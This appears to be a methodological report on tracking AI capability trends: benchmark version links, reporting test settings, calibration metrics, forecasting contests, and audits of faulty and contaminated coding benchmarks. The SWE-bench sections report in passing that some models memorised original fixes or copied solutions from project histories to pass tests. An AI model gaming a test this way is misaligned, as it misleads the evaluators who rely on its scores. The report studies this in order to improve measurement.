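The new model's score on the small budget also affects what the operator can claim. If that score is 45%, the new model leads by 5 points on the small budget and 10 on the large one. The larger budget adds 15 points to the old model's score and 20 to the new one's. No single figure then describes the improvement, and the operator can claim ten points of progress only for the large budget.

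A bridge run, which retests an old model under the new settings, corrects directly for the change, but the old model has to be available. When METR introduced version 1.1, it re-estimated 14 of 33 models. It left out others because developers had withdrawn them, they needed a different scaffold, or they were far from the frontier at release. METR had tested o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them, but with the old software. An operator that expects to change its settings should therefore do the bridge run before old models are withdrawn.

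When a bridge run is impossible, an evaluation series can keep old and new scores separate. Epoch AI enters the old and new versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks in its index, according to its *Included benchmarks*. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that the car safety programme Euro NCAP explicitly marks ratings from different eras as incomparable.

Developers' own charts often have neither safeguard. The same essay describes how Anthropic changed its tests on SWE-bench Verified between releases. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems with a planning tool. It ran Claude 4 on all 500 without that tool and with reasoning off, then turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6. Anthropic averaged over 5 runs for some models and 25 for others, but the number of runs mostly affects precision.

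OpenAI used 477 of the 500 problems. A score of 80% on those could correspond to anywhere from 76.3% to 80.9% on the full set, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23. Readers can't calculate similar limits for the effect of a change in tools or reasoning setting.

### Three designs for a trend

Using the same settings for every model, as CAISI does, supports the claim that later models do better under those settings, because differences in budget and scaffold can't explain the rise in scores. It doesn't show what the models could do with better elicitation. In AISI's cyber series, for example, a fixed token limit made progress look slower than a higher limit did. AISI had a practical reason for the limit, because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

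Alternatively, the operator can look for the best settings for each model. The resulting trend reflects better testing as well as better models, but it is closer to showing how much testers could get out of the best models at each date, which is what someone assessing risk wants to know. Old scores also go out of date, because a model tested in 2024 might do better with a scaffold from 2026. Comparing its original score with a new model's therefore overstates how much the models themselves have improved.

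The remaining option is to publish a curve for each model that shows its score at every budget up to some large limit. Readers can then compare models' scores at the same budget, or the budgets models need to reach the same score. The curves support claims such as "the new model is better at every budget" or "its lead grows with more tokens". McFadyen and colleagues recommend this option for tracking trends, provided that all the models share a protocol and range of budgets.

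A curve also helps readers judge whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the end of the curve as

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y(B) is the score at the largest budget, B. If the last doubling raised the score from 60% to 61.5%, g is about 5 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. They treat a slope below 1 as a plateau. On AISI's short cyber tasks, all ten models were still above that at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

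Curves of score against budget can mislead too, because they usually use only one scaffold, and a plateau may be caused by the scaffold rather than the model. Token counts are also an unstable measure of cost, because prices fall and differ between models. A new model that needs twice as many tokens may still be cheaper to use.

For a public series, the best basis for a trend is a set of curves that plot score against budget under shared settings, since they show the result of a fixed-budget test at every budget. The operator can add a separate score for each frontier model under the best settings it found. It should not join the two kinds of score in one line, because the difference between them would partly reflect the operator's work in finding those settings.

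### Settings to publish

Readers can rule out other explanations for a rise in scores only if they know the test settings for both the old and the new models. Even research papers often omit these settings. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on. The table lists what an operator should publish with each score.

| Setting | Rival explanation that readers can check |
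|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and type of connection | The provider ran a faulty, compressed or different version of one model |
| Scaffold and its version | The newer model had better software around it |
| Tools and internet access | The newer model had an extra tool or could look up answers |
| Reasoning setting | The operator let the newer model reason for longer |
| Enforced limits on tokens, time and steps, and how often failed runs hit them | The older model ran out of room |
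| Number of attempts and how the operator combined them | The newer model had more chances to succeed |
| Feedback and resubmission rules | The newer model learned which answers were wrong |
| Prompt and temperature | The wording or the randomness suited one model better |
| List of tasks, including those left out | The newer model faced an easier selection |
| Scoring rule, AI judge and treatment of reward hacking | The scoring became more lenient |
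| Safeguards on or off | The older model refused tasks that it could have done |
| Settings tried, time spent and tasks used for tuning | The operator worked harder on the newer model, or tuned it on the test itself |

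## Measuring whether models know when they are right

A model that gets 70 of 100 answers right is more useful if its user can tell which 30 to check. Testers usually measure this by asking the model to state a confidence, from 0% to 100%, with each answer. In this invented example, a model has answered 300 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
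| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 100 | 65 | 65% | 15 points |
| 100% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 10 points |

The model is overconfident at every level. Its average confidence is 80%, but 70% of its answers are correct. For a perfectly calibrated model, confidence and accuracy would match in every row.

### Calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers at each level of confidence:

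ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, and n_b is the number in bin b, a group of answers with similar confidence. In the example, ECE is 10 points. Some testers square the gaps, average them and take the square root, so that large gaps count for more. This root mean square version gives 10.8 points.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

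Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. The model in the example scores 0.20, and one that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns.

Discrimination is the separate ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model with 70% accuracy that attaches "70%" to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its user can't tell which answers to check. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines this as the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Confidence that carries no information, as in the 70% case, gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and the example earlier in this section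 gives 0.69. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because lowering every confidence by 30 points leaves the order unchanged.

### Better scores without better self-knowledge

Suppose a model says "90%" after every answer, and its successors do the same while getting more answers right:

| Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85 points | 0.77 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 40 points | 0.41 | 0.5 |
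| 90% | 0 points | 0.09 | 0.5 |

A chart of either error would show rapid progress, although the stated confidence never carried any information. The Brier score can be split up to show why:

Brier = G − S + a(1 − a)

G is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, S measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and a is overall accuracy. The split is exact if all answers in a bin have the same confidence. For a model that always gives 90% confidence, S is zero. As accuracy rises from 5% to 50%, G falls from 0.72 to 0.16, which outweighs the rise in a(1 − a) from 0.05 to 0.25.

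The Brier score can also get worse while a model improves. A perfectly calibrated model that always states its overall accuracy scores 0.05 at 5% accuracy and 0.25 at 50%, because it is easy to be sure of failing. A fairer comparison divides the Brier score by a(1 − a), the score from always stating the overall accuracy:

skill = 1 − Brier/(a(1 − a))

A model's skill is zero if its confidence ratings are no better than giving the same well-chosen confidence for every answer, and 100% if it is always certain and right about whether its answer is correct.

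### Overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam

The longest public record of calibration comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions by the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Its leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks models by accuracy and lists a root mean square calibration error for most of them. When the benchmark launched in early 2025, models typically had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%.

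OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did much better that April. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, checked whether this was real progress by replacing each model's stated confidence with random numbers:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
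| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

By this standard o3 was no better than random. Han and colleagues saw no clear relationship between its confidence and its accuracy. Its confidence was lower and more spread out than o1's, which reduces the error on any test where most answers are wrong. On GSM8k, a set of easy maths problems, o3 was right 97% of the time but its stated confidence averaged 84%, and its error was 24 points, compared with 4 for o1. However, o3 was less confident on the hard test than on GSM8k.

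On the current leaderboard, the most accurate model scores 54.8% with a calibration error of 39. Its accuracy is 47 points higher than o1's and its error 44 points lower, which is close to what a model that always says 90% would show. These figures would also fit a model with lower and more varied confidence, and Scale Labs doesn't publish an average confidence or AUROC that would show which explanation is right. The runner-up has 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20, the lowest on the board, so its average confidence can't be much above two thirds. Eight of the ten most accurate models still have a higher error than o3 did.

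Part of the fall in calibration error since launch comes from how the organisers chose the questions. A submission went to human reviewers only if several frontier models of the time failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. Only 13,000 of over 70,000 submissions passed this test. This kept accuracy low for those models and pushed up their calibration errors. Wrong answer keys have a similar effect on strong models. If 10% of the keys were wrong, a model that was always certain and always right would have a calibration error of 10 points.

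The series is also changing. In September 2026, the organisers released a new version of HLE-Rolling, an offshoot of the benchmark that they had been correcting for a year. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a held-out set. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original HLE as a legacy test and uses HLE-Diamond. Harder questions are likely to raise calibration errors even if the models stay the same, so tracking a trend across these versions requires testing the same models on each version and recording their confidence as well as their accuracy.

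### Old and new models on the same questions

Comparisons between model generations are easier to interpret when one team tests several at once. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions were split equally among spatial reasoning, precise calculation, specific words in well-known books, and practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

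The skill column below is calculated from the published Brier scores and accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4 | 0.191 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 14.1 | 0.149 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 | 0.103 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 19.8 | 0.213 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 | 0.103 | 28% |
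| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 18.8 | 0.227 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 | 0.367 | −48% |

Anthropic's and Google's largest models improved by more than their accuracy alone would explain. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, was by far the worst of the 15, and Opus 4.5 had a slightly higher ECE than Opus 4.1 despite a better Brier score. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the Brier score because Gemini got more answers right but Opus's confidence was more informative.

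ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare models with a baseline of 0.1875, the Brier score of someone who guesses among four options and says "25%" each time. Opus 4.1 falls short of it, but its confidence was still informative, because a model with its accuracy would score 0.220 by always stating the same well-chosen number.

The mix of questions probably makes the models' self-knowledge look better than it is. A model can get much of its measured skill by being confident about calculations and unsure about kiosks, even if it can't tell which of its calculations are wrong. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models. That baseline warrants caution because it comes from one person, and because the volunteer's accuracies in the four equally large categories average 66%, not the reported 70.5%.

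*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty without changing the type of question. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance, so the result doesn't depend on when particular people died.

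The study covered 11 models, with an analysis plan registered in advance. Across LifeEval and five existing question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. On LifeEval, they stated 34.2% confidence that their guesses were within one year of the correct answer, when the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% confidence that they were within 20 years, when it was 92.0%. Their confidence fell as the task got harder, but by too little. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect.

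The hard-easy effect makes any trend on a fixed test harder to interpret, because the test gets easier for each generation of models. Overconfidence will tend to shrink and may eventually turn into underconfidence, as with o3 on GSM8k. The calibration error could fall for years and then rise without any change in how well models judge their own answers.

LifeEval also provides the clearest evidence that reasoning models are better calibrated than other models. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 3.7 points, against 15.0 for the other six. Accuracy can't explain this gap, because the two groups scored 54.2% and 52.8%, where the best possible score was 56.8%. The reasoning models' stated confidence also followed the true probabilities much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94 against 0.48. The other group includes older and smaller models, so reasoning may not be the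 only cause. Within the reasoning group, Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher ECE than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, at 6.3 points against 4.0.

### What developers report

Developers could fill many of the gaps in this record, but most don't. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked release reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3. None reported calibration, though all gave results on dozens of benchmarks. The 2023 report on GPT-4 was an exception, showing how calibration changed when OpenAI trained the model on human feedback.

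The review was meant as an illustration, and its authors say they may have missed isolated cases. It dates from about May 2026, so it can't show whether the practice has changed in the system cards of later models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The GPT-4 result is hard for outsiders to replace, because only the developer of a closed model can compare its versions before and after it is tuned for conversation. Models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this tuning, which tends to make calibration worse even as accuracy rises. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards harms calibration too. Such rewards give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know", and most benchmarks score answers the same way. There is therefore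 no reason to assume that calibration improves with capability.

### Settings behind a calibration score

Changing the prompt can change a model's calibration score without changing its accuracy. When Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence on GSM8k, its calibration error dropped from 24 points to 9, even though it gave no explanation. ConfidenceBench's prompt defines 25 as a random guess among four options. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence ratings cluster near 25% or above 80%, with few in between, and a different wording might have produced a different pattern. An operator should publish the exact prompt and use it for every model.

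Readers also need to know how confidence was measured. A tester can ask the model to state a number or use token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Michael and colleagues compared the two methods for GPT-4o and two Llama models and found similar calibration, with stated confidence slightly better calibrated. But if a model has just written "the answer should be C", the probability of the token "C" mostly reflects that sentence rather than the model's confidence in the answer. Some developers don't release token probabilities, so a series that includes closed models usually has to rely on stated confidence.

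ECE depends on how answers are grouped into confidence bins. Suppose a model assigns 81% confidence to 50 answers and gets all of them right, then assigns 89% to another 50 and gets 35 right. With a single bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is zero. With narrower bins that separate the two groups, ECE is 19 points. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence.

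The HLE figures show that such details matter. With ten equal bins, random confidence on o3's answers should give an error of about 41 points, but Han and colleagues report 36. They also report an error of 83 points for o1. If the calculation covered every answer, the error could not be smaller than the gap between o1's average confidence and its accuracy, which is 85 points. The calculation may have left out some answers. The comparison between models and random numbers should still hold if both used the same code, but the absolute values may be several points off.

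Refusals can remove the questions a model is least sure of from the measurement. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which avoids rewarding models for refusing difficult questions. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, and most refusals in the study were to questions about the wording of books, often on copyright grounds. Michael and colleagues instead left out answers they couldn't parse and 54 hedged ones such as "maybe", then kept only the questions that every model had answered. That cut one set of logic questions from 230 to 86, and the remaining questions may be easier to judge.

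Refusals have become more common in some fields. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of HLE questions. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 56% when refusals counted as failures and 93% when another Claude model answered the questions it refused. A calibration score based on the second method would reflect both models.

Difficulty affects every measure except possibly AUROC, and it can affect AUROC too if the test mixes easy and hard topics. An operator should therefore publish accuracy next to each calibration score and break both down by difficulty. Better still, it can publish the confidence and the mark for every answer, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard measures need only these two numbers. The operator can release them without revealing the questions, and readers can then choose their own bins, treat refusals differently or calculate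 AUROC.

### Forecasting contests

Questions about future events are another way to test stated probabilities. Nobody can leak the answers, since they don't exist yet, and each round uses new questions. But difficulty changes from round to round, so raw Brier scores from 2024 and 2026 aren't comparable.

In its FutureEval series, the online forecasting platform Metaculus gives AI systems, or bots, and professional forecasters the same questions. Bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(p_bots/p_pros), where each p is the probability that a team gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average scores so far. The last column converts them into a single example.

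| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for an event the professionals put at 80%, if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

There was no upward trend in the first four seasons. The 95% interval was −28.6 to −11.4 in mid-2025 and −4.9 to 2.4 in spring 2026, a jump much too large to be chance. The change from spring to summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The difference between bots and professionals in summer could easily be chance too, although four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

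These scores measure whole systems. GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, ran several research tools in parallel, forecast with several models and combined the results of multiple runs. A bot's maker can also use a formula to correct a model's overconfidence before submitting a forecast.

Metaculus has run its own bots with nearly the same prompt since 2024, which gives a better comparison of the models themselves. In spring 2026, on the same questions, the bot using GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 against the other in-house bots, and the one using o3, a model eight months older, scored 8.5. GPT-5.1 led with 11.3, but its interval overlapped both of theirs. An in-house bot won the whole tournament in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Much of the bots' gain on professionals may therefore come from better research and better ways of combining forecasts. The 2024 prompt may also be holding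 newer models back.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate predictions. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to a scale on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect, 50 is an uninformed guess and 0 is as wrong as possible.

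Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) found that superforecasters still outperformed every model. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI had also become the first named system to rank above them on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

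The evidence for parity is weaker than that wording suggests, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The one-sided p-value was 0.14 for Google DeepMind's system, which is weak evidence that the humans did better, and 0.41 for Cassi, which is closer to a tie.

The human baseline is a bigger problem. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the models, so comparing their scores depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* stresses that the comparison is extrapolated, not head-to-head. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The human score on market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions, which count as much as 521 database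 questions in the overall result.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also objects that, with enough entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, at least one would succeed 64% of the time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. FutureEval pays for a new human comparison every season, so it relies on neither the extrapolation nor the old baseline, but it has fewer shared questions (99 in spring 2026).

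Both contests measure how useful a system's probabilities are overall, which depends on its knowledge as well as its calibration. A forecaster who gives every question the historical average can be perfectly calibrated and still score badly, and a bot can gain on the professionals by finding better news sources.

### Whether calibration is improving

Some newer models are clearly better than older ones at judging their own answers. The strongest evidence is that reasoning models were better calibrated on LifeEval than other models with almost the same accuracy, and that skill rose from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 on ConfidenceBench. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 are counterexamples, and the most accurate model on HLE may be about as confident as o1 was. These results don't show a general trend, and they come almost entirely from short questions with one right answer. Hu and colleagues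 argue that calibration matters most for agents, which have to decide when to check their work or ask for help, but none of these series tests calibration in agents.

HLE covers the most models but can't separate calibration from accuracy. ConfidenceBench and LifeEval separate them better, but each has reported only one round. Repeating LifeEval would take little work because the true probabilities come from a public table, though developers could easily train on it. A more general series could test old and new models together on fresh questions each year, using the same confidence prompt, and compare AUROC and calibration on subsets where the models have similar accuracy. If newer models still did better on those subsets, the improvement could not be explained by their getting more answers right.

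## What audits of the public record found

Costa set out to forecast from public data when AI models would reach certain milestones, but found that the data could not support the forecast and published an audit of the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. To predict capability from the amount of computing used in training, Costa needed a measure of each for the same models. Only seven of the 62 had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

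### Gaps and a dominant source

All 35 open-weight models in the sample had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026. Whether a model has both figures depends on who made it and when, so the seven complete cases aren't representative of the rest.

An analyst needs compute estimates to study whether progress would slow if developers stopped increasing training compute, and has only seven data points. Charts that plot ability against release date, such as METR's, can be made without compute estimates.

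Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) also come from a single source, METR's time horizon series. Costa measures this concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each source's share of the results. The index is 0.542, equivalent to 1.85 (1/0.542) sources of equal size.

The 73% probably overstates METR's dominance. The 52 results appear to be the 50% and 80% time horizons for each of 26 models, and METR reads both from the same fitted curve. Counting each model once would reduce METR's share to 58%. Costa worked alone, selected the systems partly for a comparison that required time horizons, and lists four known systems that the sample leaves out. The percentages therefore describe only this sample.

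The concentration still matters because METR's estimates share tasks and a method. If the long tasks are easier for AI than their human completion times suggest, every strong model's estimate is too high, and adding more models to the chart won't reveal the error. Costa proposes that several long-running programmes test the same models so that analysts can estimate each programme's bias. The UK and US institutes did this on a small scale when both tested GLM-5.2.

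### Linking old and new versions of a test

An operator that replaces its test needs a rule for converting old scores into new ones. Costa estimated such a rule for versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's series from seven models with results on both:

log₂(new time horizon) = α + β log₂(old time horizon) + ε

If the slope β is 1, the new version multiplies every time horizon by the same factor, 2^α, so the doubling time doesn't change. Costa estimates β at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, two models three doublings apart on the old version (a factor of 8) are about 3.6 doublings apart on the new one (a factor of about 12).

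Changing the version of an evaluation can create a false acceleration. Suppose models improve at a steady pace and the old version shows a doubling every 165 days. The new version will show one every 137 days (165/1.206). If an operator plots older models with their old scores and newer models with their new ones, the line gets steeper at the changeover. METR's estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed versions.

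A slope above 1 shows that the two versions give different rates of progress, but not which version is right. Seven models are too few to measure the difference precisely, and leaving out one model at a time gives slopes from 1.13 to 1.28. The method also treats the old time horizons as exact, and random errors in them tend to make the fitted slope too low.

With seven models, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a slope only if it differed from 1 by about 25%. Even a 10% difference would matter, because it would change a doubling time of 165 days to 150. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference with the same reliability would take about 31 models. Uncertainty in the slope shrinks with the square root of the number of models, which alone would imply about 44, but fewer are needed because adding models also improves the estimate of the noise. METR re-estimated 14 models for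 version 1.1, fewer than half of what this test would need.

The lower figure of 23 models comes from a second comparison, between the general knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope in this comparison depends on the scale used for the scores. In raw percentages it is 1.31, so a 10-point difference on MMLU corresponds to about 13 points on MMLU-Pro. On the logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, it is 0.98, close to a simple shift. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and more answer options, so no conversion can make the two tests equivalent. An operator that links them should at least state which scale it used and why.

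Seven models spread evenly from weak to strong determine a slope better than seven of similar ability. Costa proposes keeping such a set as a permanent panel of open-weight models, which operators would retest whenever they change a method. Developers can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. But the best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, so the panel would be least informative about the top of the scale.

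School testing has dealt with this problem for decades. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of pupils since around 1970, keeps some questions secret and reuses them in later rounds. When NAEP revised its long-term trend test in 2004, it randomly assigned pupils to take either the old version or the new one. Because the two groups were large and randomly assigned, they were about equally able, so the difference in their average scores showed the effect of the revision.

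Unlike NAEP, AI testers can give the same model both versions of a test without the first affecting its results on the second. But they can't draw thousands of models from a large population, and many of the available models are closely related and come from a few companies. A link between scores on the two versions that holds for this year's models may not hold for next year's, because developers may train them differently.

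### Faulty and leaked questions

A series can also give misleading results without changing its test, if the questions are faulty or models have already seen them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, and hidden tests are run to check whether the change works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 from an earlier one, using engineers to remove bad problems.

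OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required details that the description didn't. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

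If no legitimate solution could pass those 82 problems, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the benchmark's flaws may explain some of the apparent slowdown. OpenAI did not review the other 362 problems. Since o3 solved those consistently, any faults in them are more likely to be tests that accept bad solutions.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers and could give hints, though a separate AI judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI does not report what share of the problems each model had memorised, so nobody can adjust the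 scores for contamination.

The two defects interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the details that an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning gave, from memory, the approximate version of the software that had introduced it.

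An invented example shows what this does to a trend. If a share f of the problems is faulty, then

score = (1 − f)a + fm

where a is the model's success rate on sound problems and m is its success rate on faulty ones. Let f be 16.4%, as in the audit, and let two models both solve 90% of the sound problems. The older one passes none of the faulty problems and scores 75%. The newer one has memorised enough to pass 40% of them and scores 82%. The chart shows a gain of almost 7 points, slightly more than the real six-month gain, although the newer model is no better at fixing software.

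OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro benchmark as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety also switched its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, the date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

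| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 in the public set |
| Reviewed in depth | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 by AI agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27% to 34% |

The engineers and the AI agents disagreed most about tests lenient enough to let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. In a separate audit of all the problems, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong, the auditor judged 15% to 24% unsolvable. That range is lower partly because a problem can be faulty and still solvable. A second audit from outside OpenAI is also useful because the company's own models compete on the benchmark.

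The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, only 65.9% of the problems are free of known faults, so at least 14 points of the top score must come from faulty problems. Lenient tests and copying would each explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

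However, faulty problems can't explain the whole rise. Even if the first model had failed them all and the last had passed them all, they would account for only 34 of the 57 points. At least 23 points came from problems in which the engineers found no fault, though contamination and copying could have inflated those points too.

### Held-out and refreshed questions

Held-out questions help prevent contamination, and they can also reveal it in public questions if an operator has two sets of equal difficulty and publishes only one. A model that scores 80% on the public set and 65% on the secret set was probably trained on some of the public questions or very similar ones.

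Keeping questions secret makes faulty ones harder to find. OpenAI and the LessWrong auditor could examine SWE-Bench Pro because Scale AI had published 731 of its problems. Outsiders can't check a private set this way, though it may have just as many faults. An operator with secret questions should let outside experts review a sample and publish the error rate they find.

Some operators write new questions for every round. This limits contamination, but the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. Costa points out that refreshed tests still need explicit links if readers want to compare results across years. NIST plans to add datasets and tasks to its blind-data programme, AITE, over four phases, PYMNTS reported. NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results because the first phase has few datasets. As the programme grows, it will face the same linking problem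 as METR.

A compromise is to replace only some of the questions and use the rest to link the old and new versions of the test. But the retained questions are the oldest, so they are the most likely to have leaked. Suppose a newer model scores 80% on the retained questions and 60% on the new ones, while an older model, whose training ended before anyone wrote either set, scores 50% and 40%. The new questions are only 10 points harder for the older model, which suggests that the other 10 points of the newer model's gap come from having seen the retained questions. An operator who looked only at the newer model might attribute the full 20 points to difficulty and raise its score too much.

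The operator should therefore base the link on models that can't have seen either set. These have to be old models that still run and are good enough to solve some of the questions. A difference in difficulty can also change with ability, so the operator can't assume that the 10 points carry over to a much stronger model.

### How far academic papers lag behind

Evaluation series are a small part of what people read about AI capability. Doctors, lawyers and officials are more likely to see a paper that tests a model on work in their own field. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 such papers from 2022 to early 2026. They used ECI to compare the best model in each paper with the best model available at the time of testing.

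The median paper was 10.45 ECI points behind the frontier. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over most of that period, so the gap equals about ten months of progress. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, which means the models in papers improved at only about two thirds of the frontier's pace. A trend line drawn through the academic literature would therefore understate the frontier's rate of progress.

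The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming 365 days lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52 points, or between three and four months. Authors who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so this group may not be typical. The main analysis also assumes that papers naming only "ChatGPT" used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. Assigning these papers a model based on their date lowers the median to 9.01.

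The findings on missing settings don't depend on dates or ECI scores. Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain the full text of about a quarter of the papers and had an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, extract the details:

| Information in the full text | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether reasoning was on, for models that can reason | 21.2% |
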